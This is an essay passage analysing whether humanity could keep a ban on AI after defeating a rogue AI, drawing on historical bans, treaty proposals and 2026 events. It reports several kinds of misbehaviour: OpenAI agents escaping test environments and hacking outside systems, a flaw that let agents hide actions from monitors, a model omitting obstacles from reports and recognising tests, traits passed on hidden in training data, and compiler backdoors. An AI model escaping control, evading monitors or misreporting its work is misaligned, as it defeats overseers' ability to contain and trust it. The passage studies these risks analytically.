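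Officials let the experiments resume because they had a procedure for deciding which risks to accept, although nobody had shown in the meantime that the experiments were safe. Opinion turned again after the Covid-19 pandemic, which some people suspect began with a laboratory accident, though nobody has proved it. The government wrote stricter rules in 2024, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to funding for dangerous work of this kind until officials had replaced those rules. The United States had paused, resumed and paused again in under eleven years. A ban on AI might weaken in the same order, with exceptions for medical research first and a licensing system later.

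In 2023 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, pledged to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe. The company had never announced a pause under this pledge before dropping it in a new version of its safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

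Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it would not help anyone for the company to stop training models while competitors were "blazing ahead." The company argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. In place of the pledge, it promised to publish plans for improving safety and regular reports on the risks of its models. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found the change understandable but took it as further evidence that society was not ready for the dangers. A harsher criticism is that Anthropic dropped the pledge when it became hard to keep, which was the only time it would have mattered.

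The game partly supports both views. A company that pauses while an equal rival races gets 0.06 in the first table and −0.19 in the second, so it is rational to refuse to pause alone and to be more willing to pause with a large lead. But a company that announces this policy shows its rivals that they can't count on it to pause, which makes a joint halt harder to start. Fear of rivals is also hard to separate from the wish to keep earning, since a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars has both. Later in 2026, however, Anthropic and OpenAI each paused some training for a few weeks after accidents with their own systems.

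### How long a disaster stays in memory

Survivors of a war against AI would need no persuading to keep a ban, but their grandchildren might. *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, which Václav Fanta and two colleagues published in 2019, measured how long people stayed cautious after floods. The study covered 1,293 settlements founded over nine centuries in the basin of the Vltava, the river that runs through Prague. It compared where people built before and after each of the period's seven extreme floods.

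For about one generation after a great flood, people founded new settlements in safer places. In the second generation they moved back towards the river. The researchers concluded that memory of a flood depends on living witnesses and fades within two generations. Seven floods in nine centuries is about one every 130 years, so caution that lasts 25 or even 50 years fades long before the next flood.

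Founding dates in medieval records are often uncertain, and land beside a river is useful enough that some families may have remembered the flood and accepted the risk. Modern societies also have schools, films and safety agencies to preserve the memory of a disaster. Still, medieval villagers had an easier lesson to learn than the descendants of people who fought an AI would, because the river was in plain sight and rose a little most years. A successful ban on AI would remove every reminder of why the ban was needed.

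Fading memory also changes the game between rivals. Suppose two equal countries begin with C, the cost they imagine, at 10, which is high enough for each to pause whatever the other does. If C falls by 2% a year, then after about six years each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause too. After about 91 years C passes below 1.6, and even trust is not enough to make them pause. This happens without any change in AI or any provocation by either country.

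The early record of a ban can therefore mislead people about its future. If the chance of repeal is 0.2% a year for the first fifty years and 2% a year after that, the ban has a 90% chance of lasting fifty years but only a 33% chance of lasting a hundred.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Japan is the usual example of a country that gave up an important weapon for a long time. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon copied them. Noel Perrin claimed in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that by the end of the 16th century Japan had more guns than any other country. The Tokugawa family then won the civil wars and ruled as shoguns from 1603. From 1607 they concentrated gunmaking in a few places and required smiths to get permission for orders. Most orders came from the government, and their number dwindled. After a rebellion in 1637 and 1638, Japan fought no major battles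 with guns for over two centuries.

Perrin gave several reasons. Japan was hard to invade and had a large warrior class that disliked a weapon any farmer could use. Swords also carried a prestige that guns lacked. Perrin openly hoped to show, with nuclear weapons in mind, that people can turn back from a dangerous technology.

Historians of Japan have objected that the country never gave up guns. David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), describes how common they were in the countryside, where farmers used them against boar and deer. Lords kept companies of gunners, and schools of gunnery went on teaching. On this account, Japan stopped fighting wars, and its guns stopped improving because few people needed better ones. That seems closer to the truth than Perrin's version, but it doesn't fully explain why a country full of armed lords let its military technology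 stand still for generations.

The lack of rivals explains much of Japan's restraint with guns. The shoguns had beaten the other lords and watched them closely, and they allowed very little contact with foreigners. When rivals appeared, the restraint ended quickly. News that Britain had defeated China in the Opium War alarmed Japanese officials in the early 1840s, and in 1853 an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry steamed into the bay below Edo, now Tokyo, and demanded that Japan open its ports. Fifteen years later both sides in a Japanese civil war were using imported rifles, and in 1905 Japan defeated Russia.

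Unlike Japan's move away from guns, a worldwide ban on AI would leave no foreign countries outside it. But it would have no ruler like the shogun to enforce it, unless one country or a very close alliance came to dominate all the others. Japan's old guns and gunners made it easier to return to guns, and surviving models and small-scale AI work would similarly help people return to advanced AI.

### Restraint that has lasted

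Some restraint has held up much better. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for cases in which people had strong reasons to pursue a technology but held back. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws lessons from three such cases that Korzekwa's colleague Jeffrey Heninger had studied.

Geoengineering here means cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Korzekwa puts the benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at about a thousandth of that, yet opposition from climate scientists and activists has blocked even small experiments. Nuclear power has spread widely, but Italy banned it, and American safety rules have made plants about ten times as expensive to build. In human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might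 have made Covid-19 vaccines available more than a month sooner, but researchers didn't run any for Covid-19 until several vaccines already had approval.

In all three cases people considered it disgraceful to break the rules, and in two of them regulators could enforce them. Those regulators also had lopsided incentives, because people blame an official who approves something that goes wrong, but hardly anyone notices a benefit that never arrived. Memorable disasters also helped sustain opposition. Opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima accident, and critics of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

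Restraint also made further restraint more likely. Builders normally learn to make a technology more cheaply as they make more of it. When countries slowed the building of nuclear plants around 1970, this learning slowed too, costs rose, and there was less reason to build more plants. Opponents of geoengineering experiments object that geoengineering has not been shown to be safe, but showing that would require experiments. A ban on AI might reinforce itself in the same way if it kept people from using small systems as well as large ones, but it would also stop them from learning how to make AI safe.

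Korzekwa says he is less confident than his summary sounds. His main doubt is whether anyone was really tempted. Society would gain from cheaper clean power or earlier vaccines, but a single company could keep only part of that gain. A company with a much better AI could keep a good deal more. He adds that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a rule that prevents most plants prevents most of the danger, while a single AI system might endanger everybody. If so, a ban on AI that was only as effective as the limits on nuclear power would not be enough.

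These cases can't show how often restraint lasts, because the researchers looked for examples of it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* describes the method as brainstorming, asking around, searching the literature, and picking a promising case. Bans that collapsed within a few years would not be included. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, last edited in October 2023, also lists cases that AI Impacts had not yet investigated. One of them is landmines "in some countries and at some times", and five countries have left the landmine treaty since then.

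The three main cases are also less settled than they look. The chemist Paul Crutzen broke the scientific taboo on geoengineering with a 2006 paper, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twenty-fold. Sweden voted in 1980 to phase out nuclear power, then decided in 2010 to allow new reactors. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025.

Even if none of the three had weakened, they would be thin evidence that a ban can last. Suppose each had lasted fifty years without a break, for a total of 150 years. Even if the chance of failure were as high as 2% a year, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no failures in that time. At that rate, a ban has only about a 13% chance of lasting a century.

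## Whether the next AI would be safer

If a society returns to AI and the builders keep the new system under control, people get back the benefits they gave up and nobody has to fight again. The rebuild hazard therefore depends on both the chance that somebody builds a successor and the chance that the builders then lose control of it. If there is a 2% chance each year that somebody builds one, and builders lose control half the time, the hazard is 1% a year. If better methods cut the failures to one in twenty, the hazard would fall to 0.1% a year, even if the chance of somebody building one stayed at 2%.

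The survivors would start from a poor position, though. In the earlier made-up example, one hostile system raised the estimated chance that the next would be hostile from 50% to 82%. To get back to 50%, they would have to remove about two fifths of that risk, which they could do only by building the next system differently.

### What changes between attempts

A war against AI would prove that an AI can escape human control. Today, a developer who wants to skip a safety test can find investors and officials who think the danger is imaginary. Finding them would be much harder in a country the last AI had attacked. Engineers now study dangerous behaviour mostly in staged tests. After a war, they would also have records of a real escape, and might learn from them which defences failed first and why.

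Researchers might also have decades to work on alignment without a rival releasing a stronger model every few months. But they would have to do much of that work on small systems, and a method that works on a small system may fail on a large one, so they could learn much less in twenty years than they would by studying large systems. Governments could set up investigations like those that follow air crashes, with the power to suspend the use of a design until someone finds the fault.

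All this assumes that society survived the war. If 1,000 people knew how to make AI safe and a collapse killed 99% of the population, about ten of them would be left, probably scattered across several continents. Most of their digital papers would be lost too, but printed textbooks would preserve the older, basic methods of building AI, so that knowledge could easily outlast the knowledge of how to control it.

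Government might be worse too. Some philosophers expect a society to be less trusting, less cooperative and less democratic after a collapse, partly because democracy is more common today than for most of history. But a nuclear winter would probably do the least harm in parts of the Southern Hemisphere, which has several stable democracies, and by one rough count democracy has arisen independently about four times. In any case, democracy doesn't guarantee care with AI, since today's leading AI companies are in a democracy.

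A poorer society would have less to spend on safety and more to gain from an AI that could replace its missing doctors and engineers. Its leaders might also rush to build one for fear that a neighbouring country would do so first.

Which set of changes matters more depends largely on how much the victory destroyed. If governments shut down AI and everything else kept working, the second attempt would probably be safer than the first. After a collapse, it would probably be riskier, and the fear that might have made people careful would have faded long before they could build anything dangerous. The earlier example, in which the second attempt carried four times the risk of the first, is plausible for a collapse, but there is little reason to apply it to an orderly shutdown.

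### Whether a scare teaches

Much of the hope for a safer second attempt rests on the idea that a frightening event makes people careful. People who work on AI policy call an accident a *warning shot* if it alarms people but leaves them able to respond.

Some people who want an immediate halt to advanced AI have set out eight conditions for a warning to lead to useful action. The event must be likely, and it must happen while there is still time to act. It must do harm that people can see and feel, quickly enough that they don't get used to it, and it must surprise them. They must blame AI for it and respond by wanting less AI development rather than more. Finally, a workable policy must already exist, with advocates well placed to push it through.

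The warnings people discuss most often do poorly on this list. A pandemic designed with an AI's help would be vivid and sudden, but investigators might never establish that AI was involved, and governments would want AI to help find a vaccine. Governments might also respond to an AI-assisted attack on a power grid by buying more AI to defend it. If an army won battles with AI, other armies would be more likely to want AI than to be frightened off it.

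A war against a rogue AI would meet most of the conditions far better. The harm would be enormous and obvious, and the winners would still be able to act. The weak point is that people could all agree an AI had done it and still blame the company that built it, the government that failed to stop it or the thief who let it out. Anyone with one of those views can conclude that a more careful developer could safely try again.

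*Will there be warning shots?* sets out the sceptics' case on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares calling for a halt. It points out that by August 2025 AI models had lied to their developers, faked good behaviour and tried to escape from servers in tests, and that these events had drawn little reaction. Each was easy to dismiss because it was rare or happened in a contrived setting. Near misses are also ambiguous, because one person may conclude that the danger is real and another that nothing bad happened.

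The same page argues that Covid-19 should have led the world to ban the riskiest virus experiments, whether or not a laboratory accident caused it, and that the experiments largely continued. The American funding halt of May 2025 weakens this example a little, but it came more than five years after the pandemic began and applied to only one country. Shocks can also lead to the wrong action. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used them as an opportunity to do so, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks.

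The sceptics also think that nobody could defeat a truly superhuman AI, so any AI disaster that people survive must come from a weaker system. Survivors who defeated a rogue AI might learn how to handle weak systems and take their victory as a sign that they could handle strong ones.

However, some disasters have taught people a lot. On 27 January 1967, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. Engineers found that the probable cause was a wire with worn insulation near a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin full of pure oxygen and flammable material. They changed the spacecraft, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. If Anyone Builds It attributes this success to how well NASA's engineers already understood their machine. By contrast, when an AI misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour is rare, without finding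 out what inside the model caused it.

This seems to be the sceptics' best argument, because it explains why people learn from some scares and not others. However frightened they are, they need to be able to find the cause. A second AI may well be safer if the survivors can say why the first turned hostile, but otherwise they will be guessing at how to prevent it from happening again.

A warning can change individual minds. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a worker at an AI safety organisation recalls having put the chance of doom at 5 to 15% without quite believing it, and having found the idea of an AI escaping from a laboratory test ridiculous. After some of OpenAI's agents did roughly that in July 2026, the writer came to see serious loss of control as the default outcome. But the writer had been reading about the danger for years, and thought most of society still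 wasn't waking up to it.

### OpenAI's restarts in 2026

The July escape began a series of pauses and restarts at OpenAI, which are a small test of how much a scare changes a company's behavior. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an exercise that measures how well AI agents can exploit software flaws, when the agents went beyond their task and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

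OpenAI stopped some work immediately. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. By then it had a second reason for caution, having found on 7 August that its unreleased model Astra might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

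OpenAI used the time to cut risky experiments off from the internet more thoroughly and to extend its automatic monitoring to much more of its research. If the monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't rule it out within 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the activity. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

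OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards it already used on its released products would probably have prevented the July attack. If so, the company had adequate protection but had not applied it to its own experiments. The people who rebuild AI could likewise know the right precaution and not take it, so research alone might not make a second attempt safe.

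OpenAI gave its models the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of tests when it ran without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for Sol and also zero for Astra. This is real progress on the behaviour that caused the last accident. But OpenAI designed the test around that accident, so a perfect score is weaker evidence about other kinds of accident.

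On 3 September the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra. The company had used more than 100,000 chips in its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

The next incident came on 20 September, 23 days after the large run had restarted, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models, its second pause in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Later that month, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated model, because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model was weak at, among other things, staying within the limits of what users had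 authorised.

Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped from their closed environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. But the agents found these flaws after the August improvements, so the first restart had gone ahead with serious holes in the defences.

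Two outside nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, also found several weaknesses during a trial review in 2026, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

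On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that this was days before its rival Anthropic was due to list on the stock market. The new model was more capable but not clearly safer. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when describing its work. It was also better at evading monitoring in some tests, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test, so good scores are weaker evidence that it is safe.

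A week later, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were saying that some of their unreleased models were harder to control and might never reach the public, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). The Brazilian report is based on Axios' interviews with more than two dozen people. Options under discussion included keeping such models inside the companies and no longer training stronger ones. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them. Neither company had committed to a general halt.

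OpenAI's pauses suggest that a scare can make a developer spend a lot on safety and even give up a product, but that the effect is narrow. The company mostly fixed what had just gone wrong, decided for itself when the fixes were good enough, and restarted within weeks while its rivals kept working. A government that had briefly shut down one laboratory could expect a similar result.

They are much weaker evidence of what would follow a global catastrophe. The engineers, records and chips all survived, and nobody had to fight the agents for control. People who had lost relatives to an AI would surely wait longer than 11 days. But they might also lack staff like those who found and fixed the faults in this case.

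### What builds up during a pause

OpenAI's restarts began almost exactly where the work had stopped. After a halt of several years, developers might instead jump ahead suddenly, because better chips and methods would have accumulated in the meantime. AI researchers call this unused potential an *overhang*.

Suppose a ban stops all large training runs for three years, but chipmakers double the available computing power each year and researchers make training three times as efficient each year. Effective computing power would then grow sixfold a year, so the first training run after the ban could use 216 times as much as the last one before it. Without the ban, developers would have reached the same level in smaller steps and could have tested a system at each step. The ban removes these intermediate systems, which might have shown people what was about to go wrong, though it doesn't make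 the most capable system arrive any earlier.

The table shows how the jump depends on what keeps improving. It assumes that one developer can use everything that has built up.

| What improves during the halt | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips double and methods improve three-fold each year | 6-fold | 216-fold | 60-million-fold |
| Only methods improve, three-fold each year | 3-fold | 27-fold | 59,000-fold |
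| Only chips improve, doubling each year | 2-fold | 8-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Only methods improve, 1.1-fold each year | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold | 2.6-fold |

Supporters of a halt reply that limits on chips and research would prevent the overhang, as the last row shows. A halt alone would also slow progress in both. Companies buy most advanced chips to train and run AI, so they would order fewer if training were illegal, and researchers can't easily improve a training method they aren't allowed to try. The ten-year figures in the first two rows are therefore far too high for any real ban.

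The reply works only if the ban is stricter than many governments would choose. If companies could still run existing models, they would keep buying chips, which would be available for training as soon as the ban ended. OpenAI's pauses can't settle the matter, because growth of six-fold a year adds only about 7% in two weeks.

People could also use up an overhang gradually. A rule might let each new training run be at most three times as powerful as the one before, with testing in between, so that a 216-fold jump would take five steps. OpenAI did something like this in August, when it ran smaller experiments before restarting its largest run. Competition makes this difficult, because a country that took the whole jump at once would get ahead of one that took five steps.

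Destroying hardware has an advantage here over a ban that exists only on paper, because destroyed chips can't pile up. But after a long collapse, people who had kept a few textbooks could start on the final methods as soon as their chips were good enough. They would have much less time to get used to each stage than the first researchers, who spent decades finding out what worked while computers slowly improved.

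### What the first AI leaves behind

If rebuilders use AI models that survived the fight, any faults in those models could end up in the successor.

The most direct way to end up with another dangerous AI is to adapt a surviving model, because the new AI would start with whatever in the old weights produced the dangerous behaviour. Further training may hide a fault without removing it. If several groups started from the same file, their AIs would probably share its faults, and using one to check another would be less useful than it seemed.

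A new model could also pick up an old one's traits, less obviously, by training on text the old one wrote. Developers can remove openly hostile passages, but some traits seem to pass through text that has nothing to do with them. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. They instructed a small version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

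The same thing happened when the teacher was a model that had become hostile after training on insecure computer code. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, before training the student. The student still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a student of a normal teacher.

Some mathematics helps explain how this can happen. Suppose both models start with weights *w*, and the teacher's weights become *w* + *d*, where *d* is a small change that produces the trait. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about *Jd*, where *J* is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step towards copying those outputs, its weights change by a positive multiple of *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The dot product of this step with *d* is the same multiple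 of |*Jd*|², which can't be negative. So the step never takes the student away from the teacher, and usually brings it closer, whatever the text is about.

The argument works only if both models start from the same weights, which is also the main limit in the experiments. Number lists from the small GPT-4.1 did not pass its traits to Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Some transfer occurred between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, probably because OpenAI had built both from the same starting point.

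Later work has confirmed the effect but made it look more fragile. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) reproduced it in Google's small Gemma 3 model and found that rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computing power by adjusting a small set of extra weights and leaving the model's original ones unchanged. The paper had to concentrate on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its training service for customers works, so the paper can't fully explain the results with GPT-4.1.

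So the hidden route is probably a serious concern only if rebuilders train a close relative of the old AI on the old AI's output. A new model that starts from random weights should be fairly safe from it, but could still learn bad habits from the plain meaning of the text, such as ways to deceive an inspector. Careful filtering would help with those.

Software is another possible carrier. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how to alter a compiler, the program that turns human-readable code into something a machine can run, so that it secretly adds a back door to other programs. The altered compiler also adds the same trick to every new version of itself, so reading the source code won't reveal it. A rogue AI with access to its developer's systems could leave something similar in the tools that developers would use to build its successors. Those developers could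 avoid it by going back to software from before the AI existed, but they would have to redo years of work, and they would be most tempted to skip that step if they were in a hurry.

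## What could make the victory last

People who have beaten a rogue AI can try to stop anyone from building another, or wait until someone knows how to build a safe one. They can also give a trusted power the job of stopping dangerous successors, or prepare for one to appear. They can combine these strategies, but each affects the rebuild hazard differently.

| Strategy | Effect on the rebuild hazard | Main cost | How it could fail |
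|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting halt | Keeps it low while governments enforce the ban | The benefits of better AI, and some freedom of research | Cheating, repeal, or methods that need very few chips |
| Halt until alignment is solved | Keeps it low for a time, then makes successors less likely to go rogue | The same, for a limited time | Governments lift the halt too early, or never |
| Guardian AI or dominant coalition | Could bring it close to zero | Everyone else's ability to refuse | The guardian turns hostile, its owners abuse it, or rivals attack first |
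| Preparing for AI's return | Changes it little, but may limit the harm a successor does | Mostly money | The next AI is too strong for the preparations |

### A lasting halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a worldwide halt. All four authors work at MIRI. They wrote the treaty for a world that has not yet built superintelligence, so the winners of a war against AI would have to adapt it. Still, it is detailed enough to show what a lasting halt would involve.

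The United States and China would lead the agreement and press every other country to join. Its central rule would limit the size of training runs.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
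| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Many existing models are over the limit. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can say in advance how much training makes an AI dangerous.

Within 120 days, each country would have to move every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared building where inspectors could monitor it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private owners. At a good rate of use, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years for 10²⁴. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, and the agreement's governing council could cap yearly production to prevent any country from building up a large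 stock and then leaving the agreement.

The MIRI researchers think limits on computing power would fail on their own, because training methods keep improving. If the methods become three times as efficient each year, the largest group of chips allowed to go unmonitored would have to shrink from 16 to about five after one year, and to fewer than two after two years, to give the same protection. Inspectors would soon have to monitor home computers. One discovery could also erase years of safety margin at once, as the transformer did by cutting the computing power needed about sevenfold. A completely different kind of AI might need few specialised chips.

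Legal training runs would become dangerous too. A legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP is as large as the month-long run on 1,000 chips in the earlier example. It could produce an AI that matches the defeated one within six years if progress continued at threefold a year, but only after decades if research nearly stopped. Most of the agreement's long-term protection therefore comes from its restrictions on research.

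Those restrictions cover research into better ways to train general-purpose AI or spread training over many small sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to make them. Countries could not fund, publish or teach research the agreement prohibits. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue if it did not make AI more capable in general.

To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. They also point to a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs to make them less tempted to work for other countries' weapons programmes. But they concede a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new kind of AI unnoticed.

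If a country or company broke the rules, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort they could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb it, and other members would agree in advance not to treat this as aggression. These measures could also apply to countries that never joined. A member could leave after a year's notice, but during that year it would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Governments that left the landmine treaty gave up much less. But this requirement would be hard to enforce. As the MIRI researchers acknowledge, North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built bombs despite sanctions.

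The draft also has a weakness that would matter greatly in a dispute between its two leaders, the United States and China. At first, only they would sit on the council, and a surprise inspection would need the consent of both, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The Soviet Union could similarly veto an investigation of its germ weapons. Each country could still spy on the other and threaten force, but threatening a nuclear power is far riskier than carrying out an inspection.

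Survivors of a war against AI would have to change at least two parts of the draft agreement, including the part that lets people keep running existing models. The draft allows this because, in 2025, those models did not seem capable enough to do much to advance superintelligence. If a dangerous model already exists, governments would also have to control what people run, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures.

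The draft also leaves the world's chips intact. It accepts that without chips or chip factories, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to build what it lacked, giving others plenty of time to intervene, but it concludes that this safety isn't clearly worth switching off every AI chip. After a war that had destroyed most of the chips, people would already have lost much of what a shutdown would take from them, and they could get the extra time to intervene by not rebuilding the factories.

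A halt would be easier to start if governments had prepared for one. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. They want it built before anyone agrees to use it, and hope that people who disagree about the danger could still agree to have the option. These preparations would help only if they survived the war, but trained inspectors and lists of chip owners would probably survive better than data centres.

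### What a permanent ban would cost

Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, argued against an indefinite pause in a 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. (He is not the Barnett of the Off Switch proposal.) He thought enforcing a pause would eventually take something close to a world government. As chips and methods improved, more and more people would be able to train a dangerous AI, and a single country outside the ban could undo it. He also thought the world would lose enormous benefits, including faster economic growth and better medicine.

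The MIRI draft relies on two powerful countries, their intelligence agencies and a fairly small inspectorate rather than a world government, and companies could keep their chips. But it stays that limited only if the research restrictions work. If methods keep improving, governments must either monitor smaller and smaller computers or accept a growing hazard. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say it would be morally undesirable to try. Matthew Barnett's objection is therefore much stronger against a ban lasting centuries than against one lasting twenty years.

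The MIRI researchers also answer the objection that their agreement would help authoritarian governments. They admit that officials could misuse powers to track researchers and inspect computers, and suggest narrow powers, openness and shared international control as safeguards. They argue that the present course is worse, because if a company built an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it. This is a good reply to people who prefer a race, but it does less to reassure those who worry that the inspectors will still have those powers in two hundred years. In their comparison of strategies, Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a lasting bad regime under their favoured plan as medium, no better than under today's light regulation.

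The lost benefits are hard to estimate, but a rough calculation shows why the length of a ban matters. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could safely prevent a tenth of those deaths, which is a generous assumption, each year without it would mean 6 million avoidable deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths. A ban that removed this risk would prevent more deaths than it allowed only if it lasted less than about 133 years. Anyone who also counts the people who would never be born after an extinction would accept a far longer ban. Someone who expects less from AI, or thinks narrow medical systems could provide most of the benefit, would also accept a longer one.

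Some people would give up advanced AI for good. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, H.F. asked why humanity couldn't accept the human condition as it was for ten thousand years or more, without general AI, greatly extended lives or uploaded minds. Most of the effective altruists H.F. had talked to thought such a future was undesirable, or at least worse than it could be. In January 2024, H.F. added a note saying that, because of the discussion, permanently stalling technological progress no longer seemed realistic and even a long pause seemed doubtful.

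### A halt as a bridge

The MIRI researchers don't want a permanent ban either. Their agreement has no end date, but they intend it to last only until people can develop AI without catastrophic danger, which they think could take decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

This strategy works in two stages to lower the risk that a dangerous AI is rebuilt. During the halt, few people can build a successor. Afterwards, many people can, but the AIs they build seldom escape control. If the strategy works, safety no longer depends on every later generation keeping the ban, as it always would under a lasting halt.

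Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending the halt. Alignment researchers should have spent years solving problems in their field, and experts should agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. There should also be strong controls against misuse and theft, and a cautious development project under worldwide monitoring. Governments might also want answers to unemployment and concentrated power first. Barnett and Scher ask for "justified confidence" that work can resume without catastrophic risk. They list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a halt. They leave open how development would resume, perhaps through a single international project like the physics laboratory CERN.

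Biologists once paused some of their research until they had agreed on safety rules. In 1974 leading scientists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. At a conference in Asilomar, California, the following February, they agreed to resume most of this work under safety rules, but ruled out the most dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly infectious organisms. Governments relaxed the rules over the next few years as the experiments continued without the feared accidents. The scientists could learn from experience because they could start with weak bacteria in sealed laboratories, where an early mistake would probably have done little harm.

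An early mistake with a superhuman AI might leave no chance to try again, so a good safety record is much harder to get. If each new system had a 1% chance of going rogue, developers would still have about a one in twenty chance of building 300 without a failure. To rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence, they would therefore need about 300 successes and no failures. To rule out a rate of 0.1%, they would need about 3,000. Developers can't build this record during a halt, because the halt forbids the systems they would have to test.

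Researchers would have to rely on smaller systems and on theory. If they could explain why a method works and predict how it would fail on each larger system, they would need far fewer trials. Engineers, for example, can calculate how much load a bridge will bear without testing thousands of copies until they collapse. Nobody yet has a comparable theory for AI.

Expert agreement is a doubtful substitute for tests written in advance. After thirty years of a halt, few living experts would have worked on a large AI. Some might owe their jobs to the ban, while others would be eager to try out their life's work. A government that wanted to restart could also choose experts who agreed with it. It would be safer to write down the required tests while the memory of the war was fresh and nobody knew which country the tests would favour, though some might turn out to measure the wrong thing.

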